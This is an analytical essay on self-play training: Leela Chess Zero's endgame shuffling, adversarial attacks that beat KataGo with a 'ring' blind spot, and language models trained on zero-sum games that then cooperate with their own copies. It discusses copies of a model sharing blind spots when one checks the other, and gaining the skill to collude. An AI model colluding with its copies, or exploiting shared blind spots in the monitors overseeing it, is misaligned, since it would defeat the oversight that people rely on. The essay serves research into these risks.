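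The fifty-move rule ends the indifference. As the limit approaches, more of the lines that waste time end in a draw, which is worth 0, so their Q falls and the search can again separate good moves from bad ones. This fits Brausch's observation that Leela played properly only when a draw was near.

A later post in his thread reports that a version of the program Komodo dragged out endings in the same way. That version also used tree search, and its developers blamed the combination of the search with tablebases. Those tablebases record whether a position is won but not how far away checkmate is. If a program with a different evaluation behaves like Leela, the cause is probably not a preference that Leela's network learned.

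Some explanations were more mundane. In 2018 another user in Brausch's thread listed a fault in how the fifty-move rule was handled, which had affected almost all of Leela's training. A reply in *Leela endgame training?* blamed "rescoring", in which the developers used tablebases to correct the results of training games. Once a position has been marked as won, how the game was finished no longer affects the training.

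### The moves-left output

In May 2020, Leela Chess Zero's developers added a "moves left head", an output that predicts how much longer the game will last (*Lc0 v0.25 has been released*, 2020). They hoped it would make the search take shorter routes to a win and reduce what they called "shuffling". They also planned to use it when generating training games, so that the network itself might learn to avoid shuffling.

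The output is a single number, a forecast of the remaining half-moves, where a half-move is a move by one player. It does not by itself influence play. A rule in the search code turns it into a bonus for each move, and Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* lists the settings of that rule. Written as a formula, it is

bonus = min(s · d, m) · (1.65·|Q| − 0.65·Q²).

Here d is the number of half-moves by which a move is expected to shorten the game, s converts that into a score, and m is the largest bonus allowed, 0.03 by default. The factor in brackets grows as the position becomes more one-sided and equals 1 when Q is 1 or −1. The rule applies only if Q is above 0.80 or below −0.80. A losing side gets the bonus for lengthening the game instead.

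In one major tournament, Leela's team used stronger settings, a maximum of 0.1 and s = 0.0088. In a completely won position, a move that shortened the game by ten half-moves would earn a bonus of 0.088. Since a win is worth 1 and a draw 0, the program would lose the same amount if 8.8% of its wins became draws. A clearly winning program can therefore take slightly more risk to win sooner, but in a close game the length has no influence on its choice of move.

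This is a handwritten example of the small preference ε·f from the previous section, where f is the length of the game. Unlike a shared preference for long games, it gives two copies no common interest, because the winning side gets a bonus for a shorter game and the losing side gets one for a longer game.

In the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length*, Brian Richardson (2021) wrote that the new output did not seem to make Leela stronger but tended to reduce its "trolling" in endgames. The output is still part of the program. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) advises people who experiment with more extreme settings to raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.9 or 0.95, and the current documentation lists the rule among the standard settings.

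### Was it a taste for long games?

Leela's behaviour could have come from a learned preference for longer games. In Brausch's game it gave checkmate one move before the limit, as a player would if it wanted to prolong the game without giving up the win. But a player indifferent to the game's length would do the same if it made aimless moves until the limit forced it to act, so we can't tell from the timing whether Leela had such a preference.

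The earlier moves are better evidence. Every pawn move restarts the fifty-move count, so a player who wanted a long game would save its pawn moves and make each one just before the limit. Leela advanced a pawn on four consecutive moves, 92 to 95. Spacing them out could have made the game well over a hundred moves longer. This is only one game, and an agent could prefer long games without having the foresight to save pawn moves, but the play looks more like aimless play than deliberate delay.

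Richardson's remark supports the same conclusion. If a preference for long games had made Leela win less often, a bonus for speed should have made it stronger, but apparently the bonus did not. Leela could still have had a slight preference that affected only its choices between equally good moves.

Tablebases would allow a direct test of whether Leela prefers long games. For each won position, a researcher could compare Leela's move with a random choice among the moves that keep the win. Leela should pick slower wins than chance would if it prefers long games, but not if it is indifferent to length. Haque and colleagues had the necessary data, since their tablebases record the distance to checkmate, but they counted only moves that changed the result.

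The most likely explanation on present evidence is that Leela did not prefer quick wins because its reward did not depend on game length, and that its choice among winning moves was determined by a search that had no way to break ties between them.

### Where the goal sits

If Leela preferred long games, the preference would probably not be in its value output. Training adjusts that output to predict the results of games, so rating a won position higher merely because the game will last longer is an error. Training corrects this error directly, even if the program would have chosen the same move anyway, whereas reward alone discourages a preference only when it leads to worse results.

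The probabilities P are less constrained. They are trained to match the search, and where the search rates several moves as equal, a habit of choosing slow ones could persist. It would affect the choice of move only when the alternatives had almost the same value, as they do in a won ending.

Leela's code has no obvious place for a term that values the copy's success. The search finds the opponent's best reply by reversing the sign of the same evaluation, so the program has no separate estimate of what the copy gains. The code defines the copy's success as the program's own failure. This comes from the handwritten search, so it would be true whatever the network's weights.

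AI safety researchers have disagreed about whether programs of this kind optimise their reward at all. A common view is that, for networks that act without search, reward is better understood as something that shapes them than as something they aim at. Training strengthens whatever computations led to reward, and may produce a large collection of learned responses that includes no representation of reward.

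Some researchers hold that AlphaZero is an exception because it plans with an exact model of the game, follows lines to the end and scores them by a fixed rule for winning and losing. On this view, it aims to win however its developers trained the network. Others accept this argument for a program that chooses moves mainly by search and scores every line by an explicit reward at its end, but deny that AlphaZero as a whole fits that description. Most of its lines stop long before checkmate, so the program must score them with a learned estimate.

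A related objection is that this kind of planning pursues the real result only if its estimates are accurate, and a program that picks the highest-rated move tends to pick overrated moves. Defenders of the first view answer that networks without search also have inaccurate estimates and usually play worse.

Haque and colleagues' results suggest that the answer depends on the position. In queen against rook, one of the endings they studied closely, a 400-step search corrected all the network's mistakes in positions where the outcome was decided within a few moves and the search could reach actual results. The remaining mistakes were all in positions where the outcome was decided later and the search had to rely more on estimates.

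In another endgame, both the network and the search chose a king move that only draws. The network valued the position after that move at 0.91 and the position after a winning king move at 0.85. The search kept choosing the drawing move for thousands of steps and settled on a winning move only after about 12,000. Until then, the program was maximising its own inaccurate estimate of the result, which deeper search corrected.

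In the opening, when checkmate is dozens of moves away, AlphaZero's choice of move depends almost entirely on its estimates. Describing it as a program that optimises its reward is therefore most accurate near the end of a game. Earlier, it optimises a prediction of the reward that it learned in training, and this prediction may be wrong in positions unlike those it trained on.

The instruction to maximise that prediction is ordinary code, which anyone can read and change. Leela's developers added a preference about game length by writing a rule and choosing a few numbers. Language models usually choose their moves without this kind of search, so a preference about game length, or about the copy they are playing against, would have to be somewhere in their weights.

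## KataGo: a blind spot that both copies share

In self-play, a network can misjudge a position without hurting its results if the copy it plays against misjudges it too. The best-documented example is KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go that David Wu published in 2019. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself and chooses its moves by tree search, and by 2022 it was far stronger than any human player. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in almost every game, although that opponent plays like a beginner.

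### An attacker trained on one opponent

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, each trying to control more of it than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its *liberties*, the empty points next to it.

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's weights and trained a much smaller, randomly initialized network against it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its weights. Self-play programs learn from both players' moves, but this attacker learned only from its own, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker's search looked ahead to KataGo's turns, it took the replies from KataGo's network. A random network would have lost every game to the full program, so the attacker began against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

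The first attack relied on the rule that a game ends when both players pass. The attacker secured one corner and left a few stones scattered across the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if it had already won. Under the scoring rules it had trained with, the scattered stones kept its territory from counting, and it lost. The attacker won 99.9% of these games, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

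KataGo won 1.2% of a sample of 250 games, but after its final move it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The attacker's network estimated its own chance at 98.6%, which was almost exactly right. A neural network can therefore learn to judge such positions. The researchers suspect that KataGo had not learned to because its games against itself looked very different from these.

They then prevented KataGo from passing while the outcome was still open, and the first attacker lost every game. A second attacker, trained against this patched version, exploited a different weakness that the original also had. The table shows its results for different amounts of search.

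| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | none | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo surpasses the best humans when it searches roughly 128 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on expensive home hardware. The attacker searched only 600 positions per move. It was trained on about a million games, using 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

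The attacker beat KataGo despite being weak at Go. When the researchers put it on a public server for a month, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked among novices. A team member who was new to Go also beat the attacker.

### The ring

The attacker first builds a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that link into a ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. In one game the team analysed, this took more than a hundred moves, and KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189. The team's Go expert said that someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving moves. In most such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before it.

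People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert, learned it from the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program available on the server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack on several leading Go programs.

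The ring itself seems to cause the error. The researchers took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but hardly affected the true state of the game. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

Wu has proposed that the blind spot comes from how KataGo's network counts liberties. The network processes the board in many small steps, each combining information from neighbouring points, so it could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. That works for a line or a branching shape, but in a large ring the totals can go round and count the same liberties again. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a network that counts this way would rarely miscount.

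### Why the copy does not punish the error

Suppose Black has a ring that White could capture, but the network rates the position 0.98 for Black, almost a certain win. White is a copy, so it rates its own side −0.98. Because the network rates the ring as safe, White's search gives little weight to attacking it and Black's search gives little weight to defending it. Both play elsewhere, the ring survives and Black wins.

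Training then compares the estimate with the result. Suppose that White stumbles into the capture in one such game out of a hundred. Black's average result is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98.

The network's estimate exactly predicts the outcome of games between copies, but the position is worth −1 to Black against an opponent that knows how to capture the ring. In self-play White loses, as the network predicted, so the result does not reveal the missed capture. The move probabilities are not corrected either, because the search they learn from relied on the same estimate.

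The rare games in which White captures the ring help correct the error. If one game in a thousand contained such a ring and White captured it in 1% of those games, one game in 100,000 would expose the error. KataGo had played about 57 million games against itself, so its entire training would have included only about 570 such games. Random variation in its moves would not have added many, because surrounding a ring takes dozens of coordinated moves and the network rates the plan as pointless.

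Search helps when the capture is close. The team took ten positions where KataGo had made a losing mistake while searching 1,600 positions per move. When it searched 500,000, it chose a winning move in eight of them. The attacker adapted to deeper search by setting longer traps. KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in versions with little search, and 8.4 moves before it in versions searching 10 million positions. In five positions from other lost games, KataGo still chose a losing move after searching a billion positions.

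### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original attacker stopped winning, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the updated program, the attacker won 47% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

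Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. In one, KataGo and an attacker trained in turn for nine rounds, with KataGo playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. For the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. If the small local steps in KataGo's network caused the error, a transformer might have avoided it. The new program learned only from its own games and reached the level of top human players.

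The researchers trained new attackers against each repaired program.

| Repair | New attack | Positions searched per move by the repaired program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play from attack positions, December 2023 version | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Self-play from attack positions, May 2024 version | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
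| Nine rounds against attackers | ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same program | long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack exploits a different kind of error. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The blunder is strange because the network's input marks the moves this rule forbids.

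The repairs helped. After the nine rounds, KataGo could beat every attacker from earlier rounds, and the long-ring attack won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. But each repair left KataGo vulnerable to slightly different rings that people find no harder to handle. The attacker that won 81% of its games was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the repaired program.

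Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes little compute, so they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness. The bottleneck is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as the defence in their nine rounds. Since the transformer was also vulnerable, they suspect the self-play process is the cause. An opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the program stuck with a faulty method of judging groups.

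### Does zero-sum self-play find flaws?

KataGo's failure conflicts with a common view of self-play. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) write that agents in zero-sum self-play have a continual incentive to find new ways to attack their opponents, which naturally makes them more robust. In cooperative self-play, they write, exploiting a partner's weakness would lower the shared reward, so agents learn not to do it and remain brittle.

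Theory supports the zero-sum half of this view under ideal conditions. At equilibrium, no opponent can gain by exploiting either player. Researchers measure how far a policy is from equilibrium by its *exploitability*, which *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) defines as the average gain available to a worst-case opponent. Exploitability is zero only at equilibrium. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and each side plays both colours equally often, no opponent can average more than 0 against an equilibrium player. An attacker that wins 97.3% of its games averages about 0.95.

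The proofs that self-play reaches equilibrium assume, roughly, that training keeps exploring every line of play and can learn the right response to each. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Even at 300 moves per game, KataGo's 57 million games contained only about 17 billion positions. In all other positions, its strength depends on how well the network generalises.

Self-play can also fail by cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always adapts to its latest opponent may move from rock to paper to scissors and back. *GARIP* (2026) tests keeping the learner close to a running average reference, and reports that this helps in games where plain self-play cycles. In a game that did not cycle, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit and also beat the modified programs. Even so, a newly trained opponent won 25% of its games against the frozen program.

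KataGo's ring error need not involve cycling. A cycling learner keeps changing its strategy because its opponent keeps exploiting the current one, whereas KataGo could keep the same mistaken judgement because its copy never exploited it. Methods that only reduce cycling would not necessarily lead self-play to find the attack it missed.

The common view is still partly right. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have removed the easy exploits, and as far as they knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses in the years players had been using KataGo. Their attacker, whose reward was also strictly opposed to KataGo's, found the error because it had its own weights and trained only to beat KataGo. Opposed rewards give a player a reason to exploit any flaw it can detect, but KataGo's copy could not detect this one.

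### A shared error is not a shared goal

In KataGo's games against itself, White repeatedly passes up a winning capture. Collusion isn't needed to explain this, though someone who read only those games might suspect it. The same error can help either copy, depending on which one has the ring, and neither needs to value the other's success to make it. The error also gives them no reason to cooperate in a different game.

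The developers' repair is further evidence against collusion. They changed self-play only by starting some games with the attack already under way, so both players were still copies with opposed rewards. The program then learned to handle many of these positions. If the copies had been deliberately sparing each other, more opportunities to attack should not have made much difference.

The repair shows that KataGo's missed captures are better explained by a gap in what it had learned than by care for its copy. It does not establish that KataGo is indifferent to its copy, since a network with a weight of 0.5 on its copy's reward would also have learned to capture the ring.

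For someone using one copy to check another, it may matter little why the checker fails to report an error. If two checkers each overlook 1% of some type of error and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one error in 10,000. Two copies with identical mistakes would both miss one in 100, so the second would add nothing. Debaters that share a misconception could likewise fail to point out each other's errors, however strongly their rewards are opposed.

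Using separately trained programs helps only if they make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues' attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero with the ring attack. All these programs had learned by similar self-play, so a checker trained the same way would probably have shared their error.

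Chess programs have comparable gaps. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes collections of unusual chess problems that people can reason out but that are difficult for superhuman programs. It also mentions an attempt to improve the programs' results by combining a team of diverse policies. In Go, a beginner who would lose every ordinary game to KataGo could have pointed out that the ring was in danger.

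## Language models trained on zero-sum games that then cooperate better

KataGo plays only Go, so researchers can't test how two copies of it would play a game that rewards cooperation. A language model can play an unfamiliar game after reading the rules, so researchers can train one on zero-sum games, pair it with its own copy in a cooperative game, and compare its play with how the model played before that training. In the main experiment of this kind, training on tic-tac-toe or poker usually made the model cooperate better with its copy.

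This might alarm a designer who hoped that opposed rewards would stop copies from helping each other. The training could have made the model better at cooperative games, or made it care more about the other player. Only the second change would give copies a new motive to collude.

### Learning to reason from opposed rewards

Liu and colleagues' SPIRAL uses tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a trading game. Kuhn poker has only three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may pass or bet one more chip, so a game lasts two or three moves. In the trading game, the players exchange resources such as wheat and wood, which they value differently. Both can end up with goods they like better, but the reward is still based on one player winning and the other losing.

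Without the separate running average for each seat, which Liu and colleagues call role-conditioned advantage estimation, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps, and their maths scores fell from 35% to 12%. When training included this running average, the mean score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of maths and general reasoning. Results varied by about half a point across three random seeds. The same model reached 39.7% after training on 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

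SPIRAL's games also grew longer, from an average of 1.69 moves at the start to 9.55 at the end. Nobody can win tic-tac-toe before the fifth move, and Kuhn poker takes at least two moves, so many of the early games must have been cut short, probably by illegal moves. A model that learns the rules will play longer games whether or not it prefers them, so the increase isn't evidence of such a preference.

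GAMESMITH extends the method from three games to 29 game families with 336 variants in all. A language model wrote 26 of the families. Li and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate games that a larger model had played against itself, which raised its average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play against its own copy then raised the average to 64.9%, so most of the gain came from imitation. The model met each variant too few times for a reliable running average, so the researchers instead combined the results of the current batch with a prediction based on all the other games. When they used SPIRAL's running averages on the same games, self-play added only 0.2 points.

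In both projects, skills learned in zero-sum games carried over to exam questions, which have no opponent. Neither project trained a model on a cooperative game, and Liu and colleagues left such games to future work.

### From tic-tac-toe to Hanabi

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to reason step by step. They trained three specialists by self-play, one each on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of the card game Hanabi. A fourth model, the generalist, trained on all three games.

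In Hanabi, each player sees the other's cards but not their own. Mini Hanabi, a small version, has eight cards in two colours, numbered 1 and 2, and the players together try to lay down a 1 and then a 2 in each colour. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of three shared tokens to tell the partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. Each correct play earns both players a point, up to 4. After three wrong plays, both lose all their points.

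The researchers had each model play 1,000 games with a copy of itself. They also tested a larger version, Simple Hanabi, and a system called AutoGen, in which instances of a model solve problems by talking to each other. The AutoGen figure is an average over seven tests of maths and general knowledge. The Hanabi results are percentages of the maximum score.

| Model | Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi | AutoGen |
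|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 30.0 | 13.9 | 79.14 |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 50.48 | 29.75 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn poker specialist | 44.98 | 29.35 | 81.54 |
| Hanabi specialist | 55.55 | 33.93 | 81.54 |
| Generalist, all three games | 54.33 | 36.75 | 82.15 |
| Tic-tac-toe and poker together | 24.48 | 11.48 | 80.34 |
| Model trained with SPIRAL | 37.35 | 13.9 | 80.05 |

The tic-tac-toe specialist had never practised Hanabi, but it gained 20 points on Mini Hanabi, about 80% of the Hanabi specialist's gain. The poker specialist gained 15 points.

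Chance in the test games cannot explain gains of this size. With 1,000 games and scores between 0 and 4, the standard error is at most about 1.6 percentage points. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because Yuan and colleagues report one result per model and don't say how many training seeds they used. Their other experiments partly make up for this. They trained more specialists on tic-tac-toe or poker alone, changing how the algorithm assigned credit or how strongly it encouraged short replies. Nine self-play specialists, including the two in the table, scored between 34.8 and 50.5 on Mini Hanabi, all above the untrained model's 30.0.

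The model trained on both tic-tac-toe and poker did worse at Hanabi than the untrained one. Yuan and colleagues comment that it naturally failed to acquire cooperative skills, but this is hard to reconcile with the results of the models trained on either game alone, which did acquire some. Results may vary a good deal between training runs, or the two games may interfere with each other. Training on a single competitive game probably does help with Hanabi, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

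### What carried over

Some of the improvement has little to do with cooperation. A Hanabi game scores zero if a player's reply is malformed, and the researchers also counted games lost because a reply ran too long. The tic-tac-toe specialist lost 9.6% of its Mini Hanabi games to overlong replies. A version trained without any encouragement to be brief lost 20.4% that way and scored 38.18. If overlong replies always score zero, that version would have scored about 43.4 at the specialist's loss rate, so its extra overlong replies account for roughly two-fifths of the difference between the two versions' scores. Overlong replies may also account for part of the improvement over the untrained model.

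Yuan and colleagues suggest that tic-tac-toe teaches general skills such as planning over several turns. They also read the models' written reasoning, in which the Hanabi specialist considered whether its partner had pointed out its only red card to get it to play that card. According to a language model judge that classified failures in a debate system, the generalist ignored other agents' messages less often than the untrained model did. Paying attention to what another player is doing helps in both poker and Hanabi.

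The researchers also trained specialists against fixed opponents. The tic-tac-toe specialist trained against a search program and scored 34.93 on Mini Hanabi, while the poker specialist trained against an equilibrium strategy and scored 0.00. In the slides for their 2026 conference talk, Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Liu and colleagues saw something similar on exam questions, where the model that practised poker against a fixed commercial model averaged 33.4%, compared with 43.4% after self-play.

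The score of 0.00 doesn't measure willingness to cooperate. The model had probably begun to give illegal moves in any game other than poker, which would explain both that score and its losses in every test game of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. The untrained model won or drew many of its tic-tac-toe games. The trained model still answered exam questions almost as well as the untrained one, averaging 59.9% against 60.7%. The other fixed-opponent specialist did slightly better than the untrained model at Mini Hanabi and slightly worse at Simple Hanabi. It averaged 65.9% on the exam questions, higher than the self-play specialist's 63.5%.

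AutoGen is a second test of cooperation, but the models' scores differ little. The poker and Hanabi specialists both averaged 81.54, which does not fit the researchers' remark that models trained for cooperation excel there. Two of the seven tests are mathematics competitions with 30 and 40 questions, and each counts as much in the average as a test with hundreds. Four extra correct answers in those competitions account for 1.7 of the 2.4 points that the poker specialist gained over the untrained model.

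### Skill without regard for the copy

Even if the gains in Hanabi are entirely real, they do not show that the specialists care about their copies. Suppose again that a policy maximises its own reward plus λ times its copy's. In Hanabi both players receive the same reward r, so

U = r + λ·r = (1 + λ)·r.

For any λ above −1, the multiplier is positive and the policy prefers actions that earn the team more points. Selfish, caring and mildly spiteful players should therefore all give useful hints and play the right cards. Only a player that dislikes its partner's gains at least as much as it values its own would have no reason to cooperate.

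In the zero-sum games that trained the specialists, the corresponding multiplier was 1 − λ, and every λ below 1 led to the same moves. A model that wins at tic-tac-toe and then cooperates at Hanabi may therefore have any weight λ between −1 and 1. To narrow that range, an experimenter needs a game in which helping the partner lowers the player's own score and changes the total. If a player could give up 1 point so that its partner gained 3, it would value the exchange at 3λ − 1 and accept only if λ were above one third. Hanabi has no such choice, and neither does AutoGen, where all the instances work on one problem and have no separate scores.

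Much of the behavior also comes from the prompts. The tic-tac-toe prompt describes the model as an AI agent that makes optimal decisions to win, while the Hanabi prompt sets the highest score as the goal and explains that the game is cooperative. A language model can take its goal from such text, so the specialists may have learned something like "do well by the rules as given", which leads to competitive play in tic-tac-toe and cooperative play in Hanabi. The prompts mention another player but not that it is a copy, so any concern the model showed would not have been for the copy as such.

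Skill at cooperating matters for safety even if a model has no concern for its copy. To collude, two copies need a motive, but they also need to read each other's signals and act on them. Hanabi tests that ability, and practice against a copy at tic-tac-toe or poker usually improved it. Developers therefore cannot count on zero-sum training to leave copies bad at working together.

### Was the reward constant-sum?

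The specialists are also a flawed example of training on opposed rewards. Wins and losses at tic-tac-toe and poker cancel, but Yuan and colleagues add two further rewards on each turn. A move in the correct format earns 0.05, while a malformed one costs 10 and ends the game. The other reward depends on the length l of the reply in tokens, the word fragments that language models write:

r_length = 0.5 · max(0, 1 − (l − 11)/2037).

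The "length penalty", as printed, is a bonus. A reply of 11 tokens, the shortest that fits the format, earns 0.5. The bonus shrinks to zero as the reply grows to 2,048 tokens, and it is never negative. Each copy receives it on every turn without reducing the other copy's reward, so the total reward rises with the number of moves.

Suppose X can complete a line on the fifth move of a tic-tac-toe game. Counting that move, X has moved three times and O twice. If X passes up the line and the game fills the board, X moves five times and O four, so each copy collects two more bonuses. The value of the bonuses depends on the length of the replies, which averaged about 1,700 tokens for the tic-tac-toe specialist.

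It is unclear how this compares with a win, because the paper's description of the reward scale is inconsistent. It gives a tic-tac-toe win as 1 and says that doubling it brings the maximum reward in each game to 4, but doubling 1 gives 2. The table therefore shows both possibilities.

| Reply length | Bonus per move | Two extra moves, each copy | Two extra moves, both copies | Each copy's gain as a share of a win worth 2 | Share of a win worth 4 |
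|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 tokens | 0.55 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 55% | 28% |
| 1,700 tokens | 0.135 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 14% | 7% |
| 2,048 tokens or more | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 5% | 2.5% |

If a win is worth 2 and replies are as short as possible, X would do better to leave the line open when it has more than a 45% chance of still winning on a full board and would otherwise draw. At 1,700 tokens, that chance would need to be above about 86%. O would gain in either case because it would collect the bonuses and might avoid losing.

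The game's result always averages 0 across the two seats, so the copies can raise their average reward only through the added rewards, by writing shorter replies or playing more moves. For replies of a given length, both would do better if they agreed to fill the board every time. The training algorithm subtracts each seat's average reward, but this incentive remains because a longer game than usual still gets a higher reward than usual.

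If the program in fact deducts points for long replies, as the word "penalty" implies, both copies would prefer short games. At 1,700 tokens, a deduction on the same scale would be about 0.41 per move, or 0.36 after the format reward, so two extra moves would lower each copy's reward by about 0.73. Either scheme encourages shorter replies, but a bonus for short ones gives the two opponents a shared interest in prolonging the game, while a deduction for long ones gives them a shared interest in ending it. A trainer could avoid both by subtracting each copy's bonus from the other copy's reward, so that the total stays constant.

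There is little sign that the specialists acted on this shared interest. The tic-tac-toe specialist scored 53.70 at its own game against search programs, and the version trained without the length bonus scored 54.65, so the bonus does not seem to have discouraged it from winning. In Kuhn poker, where a game has at most three moves, the copies could gain only one extra bonus between them, yet the poker specialist also improved at Hanabi, so the bonuses probably do not explain the improvement. Comparing game lengths with and without the length bonus would be a more direct check.

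The flaw does limit what the experiment can show about strictly opposed rewards. SPIRAL's own reward is strictly zero-sum, so if Yuan and colleagues kept it, their SPIRAL model is the cleanest case in the comparison. That model gained only 7 points on Mini Hanabi and none on Simple Hanabi. The smaller gain could also come from the way SPIRAL assigns credit. When Yuan and colleagues used SPIRAL's method on all three of their games, the model scored only 24.93 on Mini Hanabi, a game it had practised.

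### Negotiation under three objectives

An older paper, *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024), varied the reward while training GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, on the game Deal or No Deal. Two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls, and each knows only how many points the items are worth to itself. They exchange messages, and then each privately submits the items it wants. If the requests are compatible, each player scores the points for its items. If not, both get zero.

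If X is the first player's item score and Y the second's, the first player's reward was

R₁ = X + λ·Y,

with λ set to 1, 0 or −1, and the second player's reward was the mirror image. Here λ is part of the reward that the trainers chose, whereas in the earlier sections it described what a policy had come to value. With λ = 1 the players share one score. With λ = 0 each wants the best items but needs a deal. With λ = −1 the rewards cancel, and a failed negotiation counts as a tie.

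In each of ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself, and was then trained to imitate the players that scored above average. The researchers tested the cooperative and mixed versions with both paid volunteers and copies.

| Objective | Score with a copy, before and after | Score with people, before and after | Agreements between copies, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 | 6.8% → 91.0% |
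| Mixed (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | 6.8% → 96.4% |

Under the mixed objective, each copy's reward did not count the other's items, but the copies still reached a deal in nearly every game. A failed negotiation left both with nothing, so they had good reason to agree. Like the selfish hunters in the Stag Hunt, they did not need to care about each other to cooperate.

As in Hanabi, much of the improvement was in basic competence. Before training, GPT-3.5 invented items, forgot what its own items were worth and submitted invalid requests. Under the mixed objective, the average score divided by the share of games that ended in a deal was about 6 points per deal both before and after training, so the trained copies mainly learned to complete a deal. Liao and colleagues report that self-play did not appear to teach negotiating tactics.

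After training under the strictly competitive objective, the copies reached more agreements with each other but did not improve against GPT-4, a stronger model that the researchers used as an outside opponent. They also routinely failed to reach agreements with people in preliminary tests. The researchers concluded that the models had overfitted to playing themselves.

The rise in agreements between these copies seems odd, because any uneven deal leaves one player with a negative reward, and that player would have got zero by refusing. The way the researchers selected training examples may explain it. Too few games ended with a positive score, so they also kept games that ended at zero, but only if the players had agreed. The model was therefore trained on even deals and not on failed negotiations, although both earn zero. This favoured agreement even though the players' rewards were strictly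 opposed.

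## How language models treat their own copies, and how to measure it

A language model enters self-play with habits learned from human writing and from fine-tuning, which usually trains it to be helpful in conversation. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests given to models, reports that models mostly score as prosocial on a standard test of how people share money, meaning that they give up some of their own payoff to benefit someone else. The review also questions whether such answers reflect values that stay the same across situations.

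Constant-sum self-play doesn't necessarily remove a disposition like this because, as in matching pennies, the reward puts no direct pressure on a weight λ below 1. The weight could still shift as a side effect, since training changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. For instance, practice at winning might become a general habit of trying to beat any other player.

No published study appears to have measured a model's regard for its copy before and after competitive training. MARSHAL compares models' Hanabi scores before and after such training, but every λ above −1 favours the same moves in that game, so the scores cannot distinguish those values. The closest study is *Coopshift* (2026), which compares versions of the same models after they have learned to imitate example answers and after later training on preferences and rewards. The later versions cooperated more in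 some single-round games, but this difference could disappear when the versions played each other repeatedly. In one form of the prisoner's dilemma, the later versions cooperated less in both single-round and repeated play. Later training can evidently change how much a model cooperates, but the direction depended on the game and the model family, and none of this training was competitive self-play.

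### Telling a model that it faces itself

Other researchers have tested finished models by telling them who the other player is. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a public goods game of 20 rounds. In each round, two players receive 10 points apiece and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the players split it evenly. If C is a player's own contribution and T the total, the player gains

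(10 − C) + 0.8·T.

Each point a player contributes lowers its own payoff by 0.2 and raises the other player's by 0.8. In a single round, a player would therefore contribute only if 0.8λ is more than 0.2, which means λ is above 0.25. Over 20 rounds, a selfish player may also contribute early to encourage the other to do the same.

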